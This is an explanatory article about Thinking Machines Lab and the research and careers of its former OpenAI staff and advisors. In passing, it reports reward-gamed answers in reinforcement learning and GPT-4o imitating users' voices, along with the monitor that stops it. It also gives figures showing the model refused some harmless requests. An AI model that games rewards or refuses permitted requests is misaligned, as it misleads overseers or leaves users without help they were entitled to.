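# Former OpenAI staff and advisors at Thinking Machines Lab: Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Kirillov, Lachman, McGrew and Radford

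## Thinking Machines Lab and the people it hired from OpenAI

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that does research and sells products based on it. Mira Murati left her job as chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in September 2024. She launched the lab in February 2025 and is its chief executive. Many of its first employees also came from OpenAI, including Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Alexander Kirillov and Jonathan Lachman. Bob McGrew and Alec Radford, who had also worked at OpenAI, became advisors to the lab by April 2025.

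Thinking Machines Lab said on its website that it existed because scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems had not kept pace with progress, a few large laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train these systems, and users found them hard to adapt to their own needs. The lab said it would publish papers and code often, and it made some commitments on safety.

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Murati's vote on the board carries enough weight to give her a majority, and the votes of founding shareholders count for 100 times those of ordinary shareholders.

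In July 2025 the lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million. The lab had no product on sale yet, so the investors were mostly backing the team and its plans. Nvidia invested a further, undisclosed sum in March 2026, as part of a deal under which the lab will deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing hardware over several years.

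### Pre-training and post-training

Most of these researchers are known for their work on one of two stages in building a language model, and the lab's products depend on the division between those stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses far more data. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers run trillions of tokens through the model and have it predict each one from those before it. For every prediction, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats.

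What comes out is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but all it does is continue text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because many web pages look like that. Post-training turns it into something a person can use. The version that OpenAI used for the original ChatGPT went roughly like this:

1. People write good answers to a range of sample requests. Engineers train the base model on these examples, with the same next-token penalty as before, until it answers requests by default. This is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of data.
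2. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. Its penalty for a pair of answers is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, *r*₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88% that a person would prefer the first answer.
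3. Reinforcement learning follows. The assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1. Without it, training tends to find odd answers that score well and that no person would want.

Developers have since added training in which an automatic check can replace the reward model's score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests. This training produced the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers also test a model for dangerous or unwanted behavior before release, and often repeat part of the process.

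Zoph led post-training at OpenAI, and Metz was one of the creators of ChatGPT. Radford is known for his work on pre-training. Lachman worked in operations.

### Tinker and Inkling

The lab's first product, Tinker, went on sale on October 1, 2025. It is a service for fine-tuning open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Customers write the training job and the lab runs it on its own computers, so they don't have to build their own systems for post-training. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, Tinker handles the difficult parts of training on many processors at once, such as scheduling the work, synchronizing the machines and recovering when one fails.

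Thinking Machines Lab released its own model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. According to the lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them, about 4%, for each token. This mixture-of-experts design divides part of the model into many sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. Inkling is also multimodal, and the lab pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

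The lab acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed," but offered it as a good starting point for customization. To demonstrate this, staff asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e", which instructions alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling drafted a plan, generated practice data and a test, ran the training job on Tinker and loaded the new parameters.

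Thinking Machines Lab describes Inkling as trained from scratch, which is accurate for the parameters. But the design draws on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model, and some of the post-training data came from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weights model from Moonshot AI. Press coverage at the time ranked Inkling as the leading open-weights model from outside China. The lab released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 31, 2026, and Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop, in November.

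The release also let anyone download the lab's main model, which settled a complaint made seventeen months earlier. TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show's discussion, noted that the lab had promised papers and code but no open models, and suggested that its talk of openness was mostly marketing.

### Who was on the team

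At launch, the lab's website credited its people with making ChatGPT, the chatbot service Character.ai, the open-weights models of the French company Mistral, and widely used research software such as PyTorch and OpenAI Gym. It also published a list of names with brief biographies, which reporters checked to see how many people had come from OpenAI.

Press reports differed widely on how many of Thinking Machines Lab's staff had worked at OpenAI. Reuters put the figure at roughly two thirds of about 30 people, in a report carried by The Hindu as *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati's AI startup comes to light*, and the headline gave the number of hires as 20. Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune on the day of the launch that "at least seven of the 29" had worked there, in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*.

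Both can technically be true, since 20 is at least seven. Goldman names seven former OpenAI people besides Murati: Zoph, Metz, Lachman, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Sam Shleifer and Stephen Roller. Her figure therefore looks like a count of only the people she named. But she then describes "the remaining employees" as including researchers from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.ai and Mistral, so a reader could easily conclude that none of the other 22 came from OpenAI.

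Her list of seven omits Schoenholz, Kirillov, Andrew Tulloch and at least two less prominent researchers, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. Her description of Shleifer and Roller as former OpenAI research scientists is unconfirmed, so it is safer to leave them out. That still gives at least ten people, not counting Murati. Reuters' figure of two thirds covers the whole team and is the better one to use.

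Some of the lab's staff have worked at several companies, so a count based only on each person's previous employer will include fewer people from OpenAI than a count of everyone who ever worked there. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now the lab's chief scientist, spent about five months at the rival company Anthropic in between. Tulloch had worked at both OpenAI and Meta.

Some of the less prominent hires had held senior technical jobs. Jacob Menick worked at OpenAI from September 2022 to February 2025, leading the work on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, and co-leading the pre-training of the larger GPT-4o, according to The Org's *Jacob Menick*. Before that he spent more than six years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. TBPN Digest lists a post-training researcher from OpenAI as "Bryden", probably Brydon Eastman (the same page misspells Zoph and Tulloch). Before the launch, Palazzolo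 and Woo reported in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati’s New Team Takes Shape* that Mianna Chen, a research program manager who prepared OpenAI's models for release, had left and planned to join Murati, but they could not tell whether the hiring was final.

Tulloch, who specialized in the computing systems behind machine learning, was the first of these people to make news by leaving. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered to buy the lab, and that when Murati declined, he tried to hire its staff one by one. Tulloch at first turned down a six-year contract worth up to $1.5 billion, but he joined Meta in October 2025. A month later, Soumith Chintala, who co-created PyTorch, left Meta for the lab.

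### Co-founders, founding team and advisors

News reports use several labels for these people, sometimes loosely. The lab has six co-founders: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Tulloch and Metz. Lightspeed, one of the lab's investors, lists them on its page *Thinking Machines*, and Contrary Research gives the same six names. The founding team is the group of roughly 30 people whom the lab announced in February 2025. It includes all six co-founders, as well as Schoenholz, Kirillov and Lachman, who are not co-founders.

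In January 2026, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, correctly called them three members of the founding team, but only two of them were co-founders. Counting Tulloch, the lab had lost three of its six co-founders within a year of its launch.

McGrew and Radford, by contrast, are advisors. That title does not imply a job at the lab or any authority over what it does, and it is not enough reason to credit either man with Tinker or Inkling.

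| Person | Role at OpenAI before the lab | Role at the lab | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Vice president of research, post-training | Co-founder, chief technology officer | Google DeepMind, vice president of research (appointment announced August 2026) |
| Luke Metz | Research scientist | Co-founder | Meta Superintelligence Labs (August 2026) |
| Sam Schoenholz | Researcher | Founding team | OpenAI (January 2026) |
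| Alexander Kirillov | Researcher, co-creator of Advanced Voice Mode | Founding team | Thinking Machines Lab (February 2025) |
| Jonathan Lachman | Head of special projects | Founding team | Thinking Machines Lab (February 2025) |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Advisor | Advisor to the lab (April 2025) |
| Alec Radford | Lead researcher | Advisor | Advisor to the lab (April 2025) |

The information on Kirillov, Lachman and the two advisors dates from the lab's first months, and any of the four may have moved since. Zoph's latest move is more certain because *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026) cites Zoph himself. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) relies on one unnamed source, who confirmed that Metz had joined Meta and would report to Alexandr Wang, the head of its AI work.

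## Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all joined Google Brain in 2016 through its residency, a one-year program that trained newcomers in AI research. Brain was one of Google's two main AI groups until the company merged it with DeepMind in 2023. The three mostly studied how neural networks learn. OpenAI hired all of them, starting in 2022.

### Barret Zoph

Zoph came to Google from the natural language group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and stayed for six years. During his residency, he and his colleague Quoc Le wrote *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They automated the design of neural networks, which researchers at the time did largely by hand, using experience and trial to choose the number of layers, their sizes and the connections between them.

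Their method used two kinds of network. One, the controller, produced a design as a string of choices: the height of the filters in the first layer, their width, their number, then the same for the next layer. A program built the "child" network that the string described, trained it on a standard set of small labeled pictures, and measured its accuracy on pictures held back from training. A score based on that accuracy was the controller's reward, *R*. The program then adjusted the controller's parameters in the direction

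(*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log *P*(*a*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the choice made at step *t*, *P*(*a*ₜ) is the probability the controller had given to it, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. If a child did better than average, every choice behind it became more likely. If it did worse, they all became less likely.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 child networks, using up to 800 processors at once. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, which beat a comparable human design by 0.09 percentage points, a tiny gain for so much computing. Zoph co-wrote a 2018 paper that cut the computing needed about a thousandfold by letting the child networks share parameters. A year later, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that trying designs at random and stopping the bad ones early did at least as well as the parameter-sharing method on two standard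 tests. A good deal of the success therefore probably came from the set of building blocks that people had chosen, and less from the controller.

His other line of work has lasted better. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus, Zoph and Noam Shazeer simplified the mixture-of-experts design. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, has a large block in each layer that processes every token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer replaced many of these blocks with a set of *N* parallel ones, the experts, and added a small router. For a token with internal representation *x*, the router computes a score *h*ᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into probabilities:

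*p*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ)

The token goes only to the expert with the highest probability, and the layer outputs that expert's result multiplied by the probability, *p*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*). Multiplying by *p*ᵢ lets training improve the router along with the rest of the model. Earlier designs sent each token to at least two experts, because researchers thought the router could not be trained without a comparison. Using one expert proved sufficient and reduced both computation and traffic between machines.

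Routers tend to collapse, however. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, so it attracts still more, and the others go to waste. To prevent this, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer added a term to the training penalty:

α · *N* · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and an even split, the term equals α. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, the term equals 4α. The formula uses *P*ᵢ as well as *f*ᵢ because *f*ᵢ is based on a count, which training cannot adjust smoothly, and *P*ᵢ changes smoothly with the router's parameters. Each expert also had a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond it skipped the expert and passed to the next layer unchanged.

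Their models reached the quality of an ordinary transformer up to seven times faster with the same computation per token. The largest had 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of the big models were unstable, and Zoph was the first author of a follow-up, *ST-MoE* (2022), which added a penalty on large router scores to stabilize training.

The lab's Inkling model shows how much computation the design saves, using only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Inkling therefore needs about 82 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used every parameter would need 1.95 trillion, almost 24 times as many. The design does not reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need any of the parameters. The computer has to keep all 975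 billion ready, and at two bytes each they fill nearly two terabytes.

This is not enough to credit Inkling to Zoph. He left the lab six months before its release, and by then mixture-of-experts was the usual choice for very large open-weights models.

Zoph joined OpenAI in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. He ran the post-training team day to day and worked on turning the company's base models into products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), a Chinese news report. He became vice president of research and announced his departure in September 2024, on the same day as Murati and Bob McGrew. He was chief technology officer at Thinking Machines Lab.

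### Luke Metz

Metz's best-known paper predates his time at Google. In 2015, he and Alec Radford were working at indico, a small Boston startup, when they wrote *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (DCGAN) with Soumith Chintala, then at Facebook's AI research group. A decade later, all three had ties to Thinking Machines Lab. Metz co-founded it, Radford advised it, and Chintala replaced Zoph there.

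A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, consists of two networks in competition. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture. The discriminator *D* takes a picture and gives the probability that it is a real photograph. Training pushes the discriminator to raise the average of

log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))

over real pictures *x* and random inputs *z*, and pushes the generator to lower it. In principle the generator's pictures become hard to tell from photographs. In practice training often broke down, especially with convolutional networks, the type that worked best on images.

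Radford, Metz and Chintala found a design that was usually stable during training. They let the networks learn how to shrink and enlarge images instead of using fixed operations, removed the fully connected hidden layers, and normalized the signals within most layers. They trained the system on several image sets, including one of about three million pictures of bedrooms, and it produced plausible new pictures of bedrooms.

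They also showed that the random inputs had acquired a usable structure. They averaged the inputs behind several pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces. The generator turned the result into smiling men. After the discriminator was trained on unlabeled pictures, a simple classifier using its internal features reached 82.8% accuracy on a different set of images. They reported that training was still sometimes unstable, with some models degrading when trained for too long.

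At Google Brain, Metz first tried to reduce that instability by training the generator to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. Learned optimizers, his main subject for the next six years, are also based on calculating through a series of training steps.

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters during training. The simplest is

θ ← θ − η · *g*

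where θ stands for the parameters, *g* is the gradient (the direction in which the penalty rises fastest) and η is a step size that an engineer picks. Adam, the standard choice for years, adds some bookkeeping about past gradients, but people wrote that rule as well. Metz replaced the rule with a small neural network. It takes in the gradient and some history and puts out the change to make. Its own parameters come from an outer round of training, in which the measure of success is how well other models learn when they use it.

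The outer round is hard to run. A slight change to the optimizer affects every later step of the inner training, so over hundreds of steps the calculated effect can grow without limit. If engineers look at only a few steps, they get an optimizer that makes quick early progress and then does badly. Metz and colleagues described both failures in *Understanding and Correcting Pathologies in the Training of Learned Optimizers* (2019). To fix them, they averaged over many slightly altered copies of the optimizer, which smooths the problem, and combined two gradient estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time.

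The largest attempt was *VeLO* (2022). Metz and colleagues trained one general-purpose optimizer on thousands of small tasks, using about 4,000 months of processor time on Google's AI chips. They reported that it needed no tuning and usually beat Adam even after Adam's step size had been tuned, though it did worse on models much larger than those in its training. Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently the next year in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* and found that, on a standard set of benchmarks, it did need tuning for each problem and was no faster than its competitors. Learned optimizers have not displaced hand-written ones in the training of large language models.

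OpenAI's credits for the original ChatGPT name both Metz and Zoph. At Thinking Machines Lab, Metz worked as a researcher.

### Sam Schoenholz

Schoenholz trained as a physicist and wrote his doctoral thesis on glassy materials, whose atoms are disordered like those of a liquid but hardly move. Physicists can't follow every atom in such a material, so they work with averages. Schoenholz applied the same approach to neural networks.

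In *Deep Information Propagation* (2017), he and colleagues at Google Brain considered a network before training, when all its weights are random. They asked what happens to two similar inputs as they pass through the layers. For a very wide network, the answer depends mostly on one number:

χ = σ² · E[φ′(√*q* · *z*)²]

Here σ² sets the spread of the random weights, φ′ is the slope of the function that each neuron applies, *q* is the typical squared size of the signals, *z* is a random number drawn from a bell curve, and E means the average. Each layer multiplies a small squared difference between two inputs by χ. The same factor governs the gradients that pass back through the network during training.

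If χ is 0.9, the squared difference shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers. The two inputs become almost indistinguishable, and the gradients fade too. If χ is 1.1, the squared difference grows 117-fold over the same depth, and tiny variations in the input overwhelm everything else. Physicists would call these the ordered and chaotic phases, and information travels furthest at the boundary between them, where χ is 1.

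The theory predicted that, on the ordered side, differences fade over a typical depth of −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9.5 when χ is 0.9. Schoenholz and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits and found that networks were trainable up to roughly six times that depth, or about 57 layers in this example. In 2018 Lechao Xiao, Schoenholz and others extended the theory to convolutional networks and used it to train one with 10,000 layers, without the shortcut connections that very deep networks normally rely on.

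Schoenholz co-wrote *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2019), a review of this field. It covers how signals travel through deep networks, which functions the networks can compute, and why trained networks work on data they have not seen. Much of the theory assumes random weights or extremely wide layers, so it is more reliable on how to start training than on what a finished model has learned.

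Schoenholz also applied machine learning to physics. He and Ekin Dogus Cubuk wrote JAX MD (2020), a program for simulating molecules that lets researchers calculate how changing the set-up would alter the outcome. He then co-wrote *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), in which a Google team predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

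When the lab announced its team in February 2025, its biography of Schoenholz credited him with leading OpenAI's reliable scaling team and the optimization of GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in 2024. The team's name suggests that it worked on a question close to his earlier research, namely whether a design that works in a small trial will still work in a training run thousands of times larger.

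### The departures of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, Murati wrote on X that the lab had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Chintala would be its new chief technology officer. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced 58 minutes later that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. Zoph would report to Simo, and the other two to Zoph.

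Reports followed on Thursday that Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were also leaving. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Guy was the fourth to go to OpenAI, so O'Connell apparently went elsewhere.

The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told staff that the lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct," the technology publication Core Memory reported. Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which Bloomberg obtained, that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo mentioned the allegation and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." Zoph and both companies either declined to comment on the record to Kahn and Goldman or did not reply.

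These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Simo gave a sequence of events and OpenAI's opinion of the allegation, but Murati could still have had the reason she reportedly gave. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes Simo's public statement that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks." If that included Zoph, OpenAI was arranging to hire him well before he raised the matter with Murati.

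There is little evidence about why Metz, Schoenholz and the others left. Much of it comes from one unnamed former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the lab's staff. This person told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages." That is at least plausible, because the lab's shares might one day have been worth a fortune, but its employees could not easily sell them, and OpenAI was closer to a stock market listing.

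The same person said people inside the lab had been frustrated with the direction of its products, but that the lab had recently dealt with this. Kahn and Goldman saw a further hint in the fact that the three would report to Simo, who ran products, rather than to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. The three may have wanted more applied work, but Zoph's next job was in research and Metz went to another AI laboratory, which is some evidence against this.

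Computing power has the weakest support of the three explanations. Kahn and Goldman describe it as a problem for young AI companies in general and cite nobody who left the lab because of it. Two months later, the lab announced its large hardware deal with Nvidia.

OpenAI may also have had a motive. Thinking Machines Lab was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike seeing founders leave. The former researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the fundraising, but this is one person's guess. Pay is the best-supported explanation for the group as a whole, though it doesn't resolve the dispute over Zoph's dismissal.

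### Later moves

OpenAI soon put Zoph in charge of selling AI to businesses, one of the areas it was counting on for revenue before its planned stock market listing. It was an odd job for a career researcher, and it lasted five months. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that he was leaving, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. Neither side gave a reason, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called the exit "unexplained." Shazeer, his co-author on the Switch Transformer, had just announced he was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI.

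Zoph instead announced on August 26 that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research. The same month, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive and Google moved some of DeepMind's teams into the parent company. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* interpreted the appointment as an attempt to hold DeepMind's research together during the reorganization, and reported that Google had not named a team for him. But a Google spokesman quoted by IT之家 said that Zoph would bring his knowledge of reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, Google's main AI model. The job sounds much closer to his first one at OpenAI than to neural architecture search.

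Metz left OpenAI that same month for Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he was due to start the week of August 24, as Fried reported.

Schoenholz's last publicly reported move is his return to OpenAI in January. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Samuel S. Schoenholz*, also lists him there, but it has no date and could refer to his first period at the company. He returned to work under Zoph, who has since left.

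## Alexander Kirillov, Jonathan Lachman, Bob McGrew and Alec Radford

Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Kirillov, Lachman, McGrew and Radford all worked on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits Schoenholz as one of two leads for optimization, which supports the lab's biography of him. Metz was one of two leads for post-training, an organization that Zoph ran with John Schulman. Kirillov led post-training for images and shared the lead for sound. Radford was a core contributor, and Lachman and McGrew appear in a list of leaders that also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive.

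### Alexander Kirillov

Before OpenAI, Kirillov worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, on segmentation, the task of deciding which pixels in a picture belong to which object. People use segmentation to cut a dog out of a photograph, for example, and biologists use it to measure cells. Researchers usually built a separate system for each use, with its own hand-drawn training examples. In *Segment Anything* (2023), Kirillov, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues set out to build one model that could serve many of these uses. Kirillov was a joint first author and a project lead.

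A user of the Segment Anything Model, or SAM, clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the object. First, a large, slow image encoder converts the picture into a grid of numbers that summarize what is at each location. This happens only once per picture. A much smaller network then combines the grid with the position of the click or box and calculates the probability that each location belongs to the object. This step takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so the user can keep clicking and watch the outline change.

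A click is often ambiguous. Someone who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it, and a model that can give only one answer tends to learn an average of the two, which is wrong either way. SAM therefore produces three masks per click, usually enough for a whole object, a part of it and a part of that part. During training, the program computed a penalty for each mask, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, and corrected the model only for

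min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃)

Training required only one of the three masks to be good, so each output could specialize. The model also estimates each mask's accuracy, so other software can pick one.

The web has plenty of text for training language models but hardly any ready-made masks. Mintun and colleagues used SAM to help produce its own training data, in three stages:

| Stage | Pictures | New masks | Human time per mask | Masks per picture |
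|---|---|---|---|---|
| People draw with SAM's help | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 20, rising to 44 |
| People add what SAM missed | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds | 44, rising to 72 |
| SAM works alone | 11 million | 1.1 billion | None | About 100 |

In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on objects and corrected SAM's masks with a digital brush and eraser. The researchers retrained the model six times on the results, and the annotators got faster as it improved. In the second stage, the software filled in the objects it could detect confidently and the annotators added the rest. These were harder to draw, so the time per mask went back up.

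In the last stage, the software placed a 32-by-32 grid of points on each picture, each point standing in for a person's click, and SAM generated masks for every point. The software kept the masks that SAM scored as accurate and that barely changed when the probability cutoff moved slightly, then removed duplicates. At 14 seconds per mask, people would have needed about 4.3 million hours to draw as many.

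To check the automatic masks, annotators corrected about 50,000 of them, in 500 randomly chosen pictures. The researchers compared each original mask with its corrected version by dividing the area that both covered by the area that at least one covered. By this strict measure, two masks of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels score only 82%. The score was above 90% for 94% of the masks. Earlier studies had put the agreement between two human annotators at 85% to 91%. The comparison somewhat overstates SAM's accuracy, because these annotators started from its masks and had little reason to redraw a border that looked fine.

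Mintun and colleagues then tested SAM on 23 sets of pictures it had not trained on, with one click per object. It beat the strongest earlier click-based program on 16 of them. When a conventional detector found the objects and SAM outlined them, SAM scored 44.7 on a standard benchmark, against 46.6 for a system trained on the benchmark's own pictures. Human raters nevertheless preferred SAM's outlines. The specialized system had probably learned some habits of the people who drew the benchmark's reference outlines.

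At OpenAI, Kirillov co-created Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT that the company began releasing in July 2024. In the previous voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received only the words, not the tone of voice, and with GPT-4 the user waited 5.4 seconds on average. Advanced Voice Mode uses GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound with a single network and responds in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation.

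Kirillov co-led audio post-training with James Betker and Yu Zhang. Part of the job was to make the model speak in the right voice. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally started to imitate the user's voice, probably because a model that has learned to continue recordings of conversations can continue as either speaker. OpenAI trained it on sample answers in a few approved voices, which the company had created with actors, and added a second program that cuts off the output if the voice changes. In internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

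Post-training also taught the model to refuse to identify people by their voices. It refused in 98% of the cases where it should have, up from 83% for an early version. It was also supposed to keep answering harmless requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, but did so only 83% of the time, up from 70%. Saachi Jain led the safety work on audio, so Kirillov was not solely responsible for these results.

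Thinking Machines Lab lists Segment Anything among the projects its people created, and considers multimodal models important because they preserve more information and capture a user's intent better. Kirillov's experience fits that plan well. His part in the lab's models is less clear. Inkling can handle images and audio, but that alone doesn't show that he worked on it. The latest evidence that he works at the lab is from reports on the launch, such as eWeek's.

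### Jonathan Lachman

Lachman's background is in government and business operations. According to The Org's *Jonathan Lachman*, an undated career profile, he studied history at Princeton and public policy at Harvard, held several posts at the Department of Defense, and became associate director for national security programs at the White House. In that job, which he held during the Obama administration, he was in effect the budget director for national security. The post is in the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' budget requests and assembles the president's budget request to Congress.

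He then became chief operating officer of Leap Motion, which made sensors that let people control a computer with hand movements. From 2018 to 2023 he was head of strategic operations at Blend, which sells software to mortgage lenders. Blend's annual revenue grew from $20 million to $250 million in that time, and it listed on the stock market in 2021. Lachman also helped run its 25-person human resources team during a change of leadership.

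OpenAI hired him in May 2023 as head of special projects. The title is vague, and The Org describes the work only as company-wide initiatives and strategic partnerships, done as a member of the senior leadership team. The GPT-4o credits list him under "additional leadership," which confirms that he was senior but doesn't specify what he did for the model.

Lachman, the founding head of operations at Murati's company, joined in January 2025, a month before its public launch, as Goldman reported. The lab has not published a description of his job. The Org's profile gives his title at the lab but also describes him as still working at OpenAI, apparently because someone updated only part of it, so it is weak evidence of where he works now.

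### Bob McGrew

McGrew worked at the payments company PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir before joining OpenAI in 2017. He started as a member of the technical staff and became vice president of research in 2018, according to All Global News' *Mira Murati's AI Startup Attracts OpenAI Talent*.

McGrew's early research at OpenAI was in robotics. A robot arm that earns a reward only for putting a block exactly on a target will almost never earn one by chance, so it has little to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Marcin Andrychowicz, McGrew and others recorded where the block ended up and trained the system as if that had been the target, so it could also learn from failed attempts.

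Two years later, McGrew was part of the team that taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The team trained the network entirely in simulation and randomly varied the cube's size, the friction and other conditions, so that the real world would be one more variation. The hand could finish the cube about 60% of the time, but only 20% from the hardest starting positions. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network handled only the physical movements.

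McGrew was a manager who eventually became chief research officer. OpenAI also listed him first of six people under "resource allocation and problem solving" for GPT-4o. A large laboratory never has enough computing power for all its projects, so deciding who gets it is a large part of running research. He announced his departure in September 2024, on the same day as Murati and Zoph and less than two weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.

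McGrew discussed these models in a 2025 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He predicted that 2025 would be "the year of reasoning," because a new technique leaves a lot of easy improvements in data, computing and algorithms. He said that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had followed within months.

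McGrew has since returned to robotics. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had co-founded Arda, a company that wants to automate manufacturing, and that it was raising $70 million at a $700 million valuation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* quotes the Journal's description of the product, which is meant to let robots run factories on their own. A video model would analyze footage from factory floors and use it to train robots, and other software would coordinate the machines and people across the whole production process.

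Slashdot's headline implies that the fundraising was complete, but the Journal described it as still under way. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* repeats the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources, so it doesn't independently confirm it. McGrew's role as a co-founder is therefore better established than the fundraising figures.

### Alec Radford

Radford joined OpenAI in 2016, soon after he and Metz wrote the DCGAN paper. The next year he trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had given the network labels for that. According to the encyclopedia article *Alec Radford*, this result led Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to think a future model trained on more varied text could learn far more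 about meaning.

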